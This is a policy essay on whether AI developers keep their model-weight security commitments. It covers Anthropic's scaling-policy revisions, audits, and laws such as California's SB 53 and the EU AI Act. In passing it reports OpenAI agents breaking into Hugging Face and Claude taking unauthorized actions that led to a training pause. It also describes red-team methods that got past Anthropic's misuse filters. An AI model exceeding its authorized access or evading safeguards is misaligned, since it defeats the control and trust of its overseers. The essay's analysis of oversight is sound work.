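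Silence is still weak evidence of poor security, because a company with no insider programme has nothing to publish, while a company that has one can choose whether to publish. Suppose that half of all companies protect their weights well, and that half of those publish evidence of it, while badly protected companies publish nothing. A third of the silent companies would then be well protected, so a score of zero for publishing nothing would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a company is well protected from one in two to one in three. If well-protected companies almost never published evidence, a zero would barely change that estimate.

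A low score can therefore be unfair to a company but still useful to the public. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they had done to meet it. A company that had done a lot could then show it easily, and outsiders could draw firmer conclusions about companies that published nothing.

### Reviews that Anthropic arranges

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of procedure. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75 percent for this promise, one of its higher marks.

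A review was probably due by the spring of 2026, but as of 26 May Anthropic had not mentioned one on its page of policy updates. One may still have taken place, because the policy does not commit the company to publishing the result. Anthropic could publish the reviewer's name, the date and whether it had passed without revealing anything about its defences.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. Two were the late round of tests and the tests that did not establish the required safety margin. Anthropic had also changed some tests without changing the policy that specified them, and had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. All four shortfalls concerned model testing rather than security. Security may have been in order, but a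 weak control is also much harder to spot than a missed test deadline. Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

Employees can see more than any reviewer. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to investigate their reports promptly, protect them from retaliation and update its board on the reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. In February 2026, Anthropic also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. This could matter a good deal for security, because the security wording has confused even the people responsible for it. For example, an engineer who is unsure whether a colleague counts as a sophisticated insider can now ask without accusing anyone. Anthropic's public log up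 to late May 2026 contains no staff reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used these channels for a security problem.

The most promising check is the outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic must send the report, with only the redactions the law requires, to at least one reviewer within a week of giving it to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise Anthropic freely but cannot reveal confidential information. The reviewing organisation and its reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff.

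These are good terms, but they have two weaknesses when it comes to the theft of model weights. First, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board, so the public comments can arrive more than a month after the decision they are meant to scrutinise. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished earlier in future. Second, the policy requires reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but not in information security. Someone skilled at detecting whether a model deceives its testers may not know whether a crime syndicate could copy its weights.

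METR's October 2026 review covered the section of Anthropic's August report on models pursuing their own goals, so it did not assess how well Anthropic protects its model weights. Anthropic's safety framework requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate research. Anthropic kept the framework's section on external review in the July 2026 version.

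### What incidents have revealed

Incidents can test safeguards that no outsider has permission to examine. Companies disclosed two relevant incidents in 2026, although neither involved the theft of model weights.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began rebuilding its research systems so that one compromised task could not reach the internet, which implies that one previously could. Yet the security practices it had published in May 2026 already included limits on outgoing connections. A thief who took over such a task might have sent out the model weights by the same route, although such a large file would be harder to move unnoticed than an agent's commands. The incident therefore suggests a gap in OpenAI's defences against theft. However, OpenAI had promised to follow certain practices and had not guaranteed their results, so the incident does not establish that it broke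 a promise.

The second incident, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors' conversations, shows how little evaluators can detect with a scorecard. During the gap, SaferAI ranked Anthropic's framework first, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company its highest overall grade. Neither could have found the gap by reading documents.

The public record of thefts is also more likely to omit those by states. The leaks that RAND counted in 2024 became known because copies of the models spread. A foreign intelligence service would want to keep a theft of weights secret, and the victim might never find out. A low number of known thefts would therefore be stronger evidence that activists and disgruntled employees have failed to steal weights than that states have failed.

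### Would a confidential audit work?

Companies have good reason not to publish the limits on their network traffic or a list of people with access to the model weights, but much less reason to withhold them from an auditor who agrees to keep them secret. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion of the post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, one commenter suggested that an outside auditor read any policy Anthropic did not want to publish, then tell the public whether it was good or raised concerns.

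To check weight security, the auditor could hire a team to try to steal the weights, then publish which attackers the team imitated, how long it tried and whether it succeeded. Thieves would learn very little from a report that the team failed, but a report that it succeeded is more dangerous because they would learn from it that there is a way in. The auditor could hold that report back until the company had fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws, though the public would then learn of the weakness late.

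Wang and colleagues make a more modest case for openness. For each of their three questions about weight security, at least one company had published evidence, so they argue that others could probably disclose as much without weakening their security. They are probably right, but these disclosures were very basic. A company can truthfully publish that it has an insider threat programme even if the programme is useless.

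An audit could create a security risk, because the auditor's notes would describe the company's weak points and the auditor might be easier to steal from than the company. Auditors who depend on developers for their income may also be reluctant to fail them. The Future of Life Institute raised a similar concern about the outside groups that test models, some of which take payment from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's rule against reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on companies like itself would help, though a firm that gets half its revenue from them would still be allowed.

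An auditor also needs a standard to apply. Anthropic's list of attackers and Google's use of RAND's levels would each give a testing team types of attackers to imitate. OpenAI names no specific attackers, so even an auditor with complete access could confirm that its listed practices were in place but not that they were sufficient.

I think getting access at all is a bigger problem than these difficulties, and that the need for secrecy is more a reason to choose auditors carefully than to do without them.

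Anthropic says the obstacle is that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, because a new auditing body needs to know it will have clients.

Outside security testing need not be expensive. RAND put the cost of an SL3-sized attack at up to $1 million. A company of 1,000 people might spend $20 million to $40 million a year on security staff, so a yearly $1 million test would add 2.5 to 5 percent. An SL4 test would cost up to ten times as much, and private testers could not legally intercept communications or call on an intelligence agency for help. They could therefore find weaknesses in a developer's defences against states but not confirm that those defences would hold.

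## Can laws hold developers to their security promises?

A private tester can report that a developer protects its model weights badly, but only a regulator or a court can penalise the developer. Laws can require a developer to publish how it protects its weights, to do what it published, or to meet a minimum level of security regardless of what it published. In early December 2026, American AI laws included the first two requirements but no minimum, while the European Union had a minimum in very general terms.

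| Law | Duty to publish | Duty to follow | Minimum security |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, with fines since 2 August 2026 | Mostly to regulators | Through a voluntary code | "Adequate" protection |
| US consumer protection law | No | Only if breaking the promise misleads customers | Rarely |
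| US securities law | Important risks, once a company sells shares to the public | Only if breaking the promise misleads investors | No |

### What California requires

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

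This clause is broad. Claude's weights presumably count as "unreleased" because Anthropic has never published them, even though customers use the model. The clause also covers both internal and external parties, so a company can't exclude a cloud provider's staff by arguing about what "insider" means, as happened in the dispute over *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

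A company only has to describe its approach to security. A statement that it vets its staff and locks its server rooms would cover the subject. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) observed that the July 2025 draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain why California lets companies choose their own practices while it collects evidence for later laws. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, and late ones may leave people exposed. Companies also have much of the expertise. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports.

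SB 53 also restricts how companies change and describe their frameworks. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company may redact details that would help attackers, such as a limit on network traffic, but must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

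Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a long lapse might count as one or many.

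The law has two other gaps that matter for theft. First, a company has to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and quietly used it for research would probably cause neither. Anthropic (2026) has proposed counting any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Second, a company might train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is below the law's computing threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

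Employees may do more than the Attorney General to expose security failures. But SB 53's special protections for staff who report violations cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. That probably includes a security engineer, but a researcher who realises how easily they could take the model weights may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

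### The May 2025 change under SB 53

SB 53 was not yet in force in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded insiders with access to the weights from its ASL-3 Security Standard. Suppose that the law had been in force then and that the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under it.

The Attorney General would first have had to decide whether the change was material. Anthropic called it minor, and if that was right, the company would have owed no justification. The better view is that removing a whole class of thieves from a security standard is material. In that case, Anthropic would have had until 13 June to publish the new text and its reasons. It released Claude Opus 4 and put the standard into force on 22 May, so it could legally have kept the change private for the standard's first 22 days. It published both at once, sooner than the law would have required.

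SB 53 also sets no standard for how good a justification must be. Anthropic's argument that only a "relatively small number of employees" could steal the weights would probably have satisfied the law, even without the number of employees.

The duty to follow the framework would have had more force, because revising the framework doesn't excuse a breach of the earlier version. Suppose Anthropic had concluded on 5 May that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security. If its controls did not meet the old footnote and it had no adequate substitute, it would have been breaking the law from then until 14 May. Greenblatt could only suspect something like this from outside, but the Attorney General could have sued and sought the internal records. To win, the state would still have had to prove when Anthropic reached that conclusion and that its controls did not deal with "most insider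 risk". Anthropic's lawyers could have disputed the meaning of "most" at length. Under the policy, Anthropic's executives decided what unclear wording meant, but a court would not have had to accept their reading.

The ban on misleading statements would probably have been less useful to the state. Someone who read only Anthropic's executive summary could have missed the exclusion of insiders, but the company had disclosed the exclusion elsewhere and so would have had a good defence.

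At most, the state could have penalised Anthropic for a breach of about nine days. The weaker standard would have stayed in place because California sets no minimum for security.

Anthropic's actual legal position is different, because it doesn't treat the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under SB 53. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic wrote that this document would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". If that division holds, Anthropic could make the same change to the policy today without triggering the 30-day rule or the duty to follow its framework. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it removed the policy's promise to protect against state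 attackers.

The Attorney General could dispute the division between Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. Anthropic could answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has chosen one. The ban on misleading statements applies either way, because it covers anything a developer states about managing catastrophic risk. A false claim about weight security in a Risk Report could therefore break the law even if the report is separate from the compliance framework.

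### The complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI also keeps its legal document separate from its older policy, and this has already led to an accusation. It promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

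OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no category for loss of control, one of the four dangers. If a court found three violations, the fines could reach $3 million.

The complaint doesn't concern weight security, but it shows what makes a promise enforceable. OpenAI's promise was specific, and outsiders could see that the tiers were missing because SB 53 requires the company, whenever it releases a new frontier model, to summarise the assessments its framework calls for. The release report must also summarise other steps taken to fulfil the framework, which could include protecting the weights. But a statement that the company had followed its usual security practices might satisfy that requirement, and nobody outside could check it.

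### New York and Washington

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amended Act closely follows California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer among the required contents of a developer's framework, and Davis Polk describes a definition of catastrophic risk similar to California's. Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. These laws give more states a role in enforcement but do not raise the level of security required.

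CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

No federal statute sets a minimum level of security for model weights. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to CSIS, the US government has stated that it wants to replace the patchwork of state laws.

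The effect on security would depend on what replaced them. Anthropic proposed in 2025 that federal law should require companies to publish their frameworks and make it illegal to lie about following them, without prescribing particular technical methods. This would extend duties like California's to the whole country. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, goes further. It would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and would place independent examiners inside the companies. If those safeguards covered theft, they would set a legal minimum for weight security.

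The White House has so far chosen a voluntary approach. In October 2026 it released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with some leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

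### The European minimum

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, whatever the companies have promised. The Act doesn't define "adequate", and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code, which is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing and following the code, or they must find another way.

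The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes the code's Commitment 6 as a promise by signatories to provide "adequate cybersecurity protection for models and physical infrastructure along the entire lifecycle". Each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its protections should stop. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the measures depend on that goal but must protect against insiders and safeguard unreleased model weights.

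The code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's 2025 footnote. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, mostly the same people Anthropic excluded from the threats ASL-3 covers. The two texts are still compatible, because Anthropic can screen these people and limit their access, as the code requires, without claiming that its controls would stop a determined insider.

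Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Anthropic said the code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

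The Commission's power to demand documents may matter as much as its fines. It can ask for the results of a simulated break-in or a list of people with access to the weights, which companies don't publish. It then has to judge whether a company is defending against the right attackers and whether its defences are adequate, without a fixed scale such as RAND's. The Act's coverage of models that a company uses only internally is less clear, and such a model could be the one a foreign state most wants to steal.

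### Misleading customers and investors

Existing US law applies even to promises that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has often used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' personal data as promised.

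Weight security fits this test less well, because stealing a model mainly endangers people who aren't its customers. But some businesses may choose Anthropic because they believe it is unusually careful, and the FTC could argue that the company misled them with a false security promise. For a first offence, the agency usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. The order could turn a voluntary security promise into one that the company can't rewrite.

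In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas don't show that either company misled anyone, but the FTC could use them to learn more about the companies' safeguards than public scorecards reveal, especially if the request covers the security of model weights.

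Under securities law, investors can sue when a company's share-offering documents mislead them. In an initial public offering, they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list whatever might go wrong. Anthropic's October 2026 filing had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

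These warnings protect Anthropic, because an investor who read that safety measures might fall behind will find it hard to claim that the company hid the possibility. However, American courts have accepted that warning of a possible event can be misleading if the company knows it has already happened. A company that warned its models might be stolen while concealing a known theft could therefore be liable. Investors could recover only their losses on the shares, which may have little to do with the harm a stolen model does to everyone else.

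Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He read it as saying that most steps to slow AI development would have to be industry-wide. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced a unilateral delay to pretraining, partly to improve the protection of its weights. This was more than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing, the document in which a false promise would have been most expensive.

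### Do legal duties make companies promise less?

A company that faces a fine for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", the Midas Project's founder told Forlini and Nolan. Vague rules carry even less risk for the company, and Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks they graded were already so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

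Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate documents to comply with the law instead of using their established policies. Anthropic said its voluntary policy would reflect best practices "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". This allows a company to keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where a prosecutor is least likely to enforce them.

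Fear of SB 53 is a poor explanation for the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already placed the policy outside its legal framework, so it had little legal reason to weaken it, and it gave other reasons for doing so. The fines are also too small to make much difference. If a security measure costs $20 million a year, and skipping it brings a one in ten chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $100,000, which is a weak reason either to keep an expensive promise or to drop one. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that exposed internal records, would probably worry a company more.

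The legal documents are also broader in some ways. Anthropic lists hacking, nuclear threats and harmful manipulation among the risks in its compliance framework, while the thresholds in its voluntary policy cover none of them. OpenAI's legal framework added loss of control. Google raised its recommended security for dangerous models in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. These examples suggest that companies don't always weaken their promises as soon as those promises have legal consequences, though they don't show that the law led anyone to protect weights better.

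Anthropic supported SB 53, including its penalties for companies that break their commitments, and predicted that it would stop developers from abandoning safety practices "quietly". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that Anthropic's own rewrite exposed a kind of failure that current laws can't address. Both are partly right, because Anthropic published its rewrite with long explanations, but SB 53 lets a company weaken even the framework it requires as long as the company publishes the change and a justification.

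California could close part of the gap by treating every policy a developer publishes for managing catastrophic risk as a framework under SB 53. Anthropic would then have to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy or face penalties. It would also have a much stronger legal reason to remove any commitment it wasn't sure it could meet, unless the state also set minimum requirements.

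## Does a promise constrain a company that can rewrite it?

California can fine a developer for violating the safety framework that state law requires, but Anthropic makes its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that it can rewrite. Observers have interpreted that policy in three ways.

Some read Anthropic's policy as a binding constraint that removed the option of continuing without adequate security. Anthropic's wording encouraged this reading; in 2025, the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. When the company rewrote the policy in 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause.

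Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees the policy as a forcing function, which can succeed even if the company misses the target or later changes it.

When Greenblatt criticised the insider footnote in May 2025, a commenter replied that such policies exist to make a company look responsible, and that the company would revise the policy or the tests whenever they got in the way of a release. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic's employees did not see it that way, and that Amodei probably didn't either, but he mostly agreed that the policy was toothless. If Anthropic's leaders could not meet a subjective requirement, he expected them to do whatever they thought best, which might mean working within the wording, editing it in defensible ways, or openly loosening it and pointing to less careful competitors. They did the last of these nine months later.

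The three views predict different behaviour, especially once a promise becomes expensive.

| View | While the promise is cheap | Once it is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Binding constraint | The company prepares early because it expects to have to comply | It delays, pays or turns down business, and leaves the text alone |
| Forcing function | Staff get people and money they would otherwise lack | It does much of the work, then misses or adjusts the target |
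| Publicity | The company gains recruits and customers but works as it would have anyway | It rewrites the text or interprets it generously |

A promise that serves as publicity can still constrain a company somewhat. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. A company that recruits this way could lose recruits if it abandons the practice.

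### Who can change the text

Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can object but cannot block a change. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or invite comments.

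The Trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over the policy itself. As GovAI notes, some Risk Reports need the Trust's approval as well as the board's. But the board could amend the policy to remove that requirement after consulting the Trust. The Trust's stronger power is over who sits on the board. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the directors. Trustees who objected to an amendment might therefore be able to replace the directors who approved it, though this would be slow, and drastic if the amendment were minor.

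A notice period would make late changes harder. Suppose any change weakening a safeguard took effect 90 days after publication. The insider footnote of 14 May 2025 would then have applied from 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under the old wording, find a substitute or wait. But a harmful rule would also stay in force for three more months. Someone would also have to decide which changes weaken a safeguard, and Anthropic called the footnote a "minor revision".

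Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. He began pushing for what became version 3.0 in February 2025, and the company adopted it a year later, after a process he describes as very long and effortful. Yet Anthropic changed the insider footnote only 44 days after the previous version took effect. Resistance to changing a clause seems to depend mostly on how many people notice and care about it.

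### What "commit" meant in 2023

In 2023, a critic complained online that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critic clearly hadn't read it. He quoted its commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's models outgrew the company's ability to follow the required safety procedures. He added that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause, and that Anthropic had committed to setting conditions for ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

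Anthropic dropped the commitment about the next level in March 2025 and the commitment to pause in February 2026. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, then quoted Hubinger's comments back to him and called the rewrite a meaningful breaking of a promise. He acknowledged that the policy had always allowed revisions. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had often dismissed people who expected the company to revise it.

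Hubinger replied that he had been disputing the critic's claim that the text was unclear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question. He also said he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely and thought people should expect less from the policies than before.

Habryka answered with a comparison in which a LessWrong user worries that the site might share private messages, and Habryka replies that the privacy policy clearly commits the site never to do so. A week later, he changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and sends the messages to strangers. When the user complains, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood.

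Habryka has the better argument about the word "commit". The critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and Hubinger's answer gave people a reason to rely on the company. But the comparison to a forum user is too harsh. The forum user is clearly harmed right away, while Anthropic explained its change at length and, by its own account, made it before reaching the thresholds that mattered most.

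Habryka says people did rely on the promise. He recalls that when he told people who wanted America to beat China in AI that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to being able to stop that. Someone who had worked on AI security replied to him that they had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue top-level security, and Habryka said he meant people outside the security field. He had argued for years that a company could not achieve such security without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky has since written that even when he first promoted these policies, he thought protection against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very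 soon.

Hubinger's argument about regulation is open to a different objection. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who blames AI companies for stalling regulation. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to some other companies, because Anthropic supported SB 53, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to pause.

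### The cheaper way out

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes gain by limiting their own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. Promises work similarly, and Schelling noted that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

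Anthropic kept the ability to rewrite its security promises. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, B the cost of openly breaking it, and R the cost of rewriting it first. A company that cares only about these costs keeps the promise if C is smaller than both B and R. Suppose that openly breaking a security promise would cost a company $100 million in lost business, but rewriting it would bring criticism that costs the company only $1 million. The company would then keep the promise only if doing so cost less than $1 million. Fines for breaking a framework raise B but not R.

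Leaders who care about safety may keep a promise even when they could easily rewrite it. In that case, their values constrain the company, and they might have acted the same way without a promise. The promise matters more if those leaders change their minds or leave.

A promise could help a company's leaders resist pressure from other people. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might use its policy to withstand investors who wanted it to spend less on safety and security. Schelling described how negotiators can gain an advantage from instructions they have no power to change. But Anthropic's investors know that its chief executive can propose changes to the policy. This weakness has mattered more since November 2026, when the company's shares became available to the public.

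Schelling also recommended dividing a large promise into small ones, so that each side can test the other with little at stake. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap does this better than the original pledge to pause, because its goals fall due every few months, while outsiders could properly test the pledge only when the stakes were highest. But a company that meets many small goals might still abandon an expensive one.

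### The chemical industry's promises

Chemical companies have been making voluntary promises for longer than AI developers have. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety practices that all its members had to adopt. In the programme's early years, members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

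In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how harmful each chemical was. They compared each company's plants with the emissions expected from plants of the same size and type. Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work.

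Later research complicated this result. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who corrected for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants. But in a separate study, they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent. One possible explanation is that accidents are expensive for a plant's owner, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Theft of model weights resembles both, because the developer loses a valuable secret but most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. By this reasoning, a voluntary promise should work better against industrial spies than against a state that copies a model quietly and never competes with its owner for customers.

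The chemical companies shared one programme and one reputation, so a careless member could hide among the others. Each AI developer publishes its own framework, so critics can blame it by name, which may make its promises stronger. King and Lenox could measure pollution only because the law made factories report it. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of weight security, so researchers cannot yet run the same test on AI developers.

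### What changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky gives the most detailed evidence that Anthropic's policy changed what its employees did. He calls the filters against misuse a partial success, and believes they are harder to get around than they would have been without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy. Other teams, with different priorities, had to build the filters into products, limit their cost, respond to customers whose harmless questions were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the filters too. The public goal gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to involve all of these teams.

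Publishing the reasoning also affected internal discussions. Karnofsky recalls that when staff considered changing the filters, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the ASL-3 report.

He says the policy made Anthropic build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he thinks was good. He is less sure that the extra focus on model weights and traffic limits was worth the general security work it may have displaced.

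The forcing function stopped working with ASL-4, because protection against states seemed so far out of reach that staff lost their sense of urgency. They could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that goals should be ambitious but achievable, noting that he runs five kilometres faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

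Karnofsky helped invent these policies, advised Anthropic on carrying out its own, and led the rewrite. He concludes that the first version did some good and that the second is better, but he has reasons to favour both conclusions. His doubts are more convincing, because they reflect badly on his own work. He accepts responsibility for overemphasising weight security, and he is unsure whether the filters deserved all the attention they got. He cannot know what Anthropic would have built without the policy, since any company selling a valuable model has commercial reasons to protect it.

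Outsiders can check the filters a little better than they can check the security. Habryka doubted the filters were much of an obstacle because he believed about ten hours of effort could get around any model's safeguards. Another participant pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which was outside the scope of the ASL-3 filters. Someone from the team behind that example agreed, but said a later method, which took roughly 40 hours of work, had got past the biological filters too. The team reported it and Anthropic fixed it. Even a sincere insider can overrate a safeguard. When Karnofsky praised the filters in February 2026, they had been missing from contractors' conversations for nine months, and Anthropic had not yet noticed.

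### Four signs, and the record so far

Outsiders can learn most about a company from its promises when keeping them is expensive. They could look for a delayed release, a rejected deal, some other large sacrifice, or a refusal to weaken the promise when someone proposed it. In each case, they would also need evidence that the company acted because of the promise.

Anthropic has delayed work several times. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its AI work after the summer's incidents, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

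The policy did not require any of these delays. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, when OpenAI was holding back Astra, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's halt is some evidence against this prediction, since the company had promised one in its framework. Anthropic's delays are evidence that its leaders take the risks seriously, but they are only weak evidence that its written policy constrains them.

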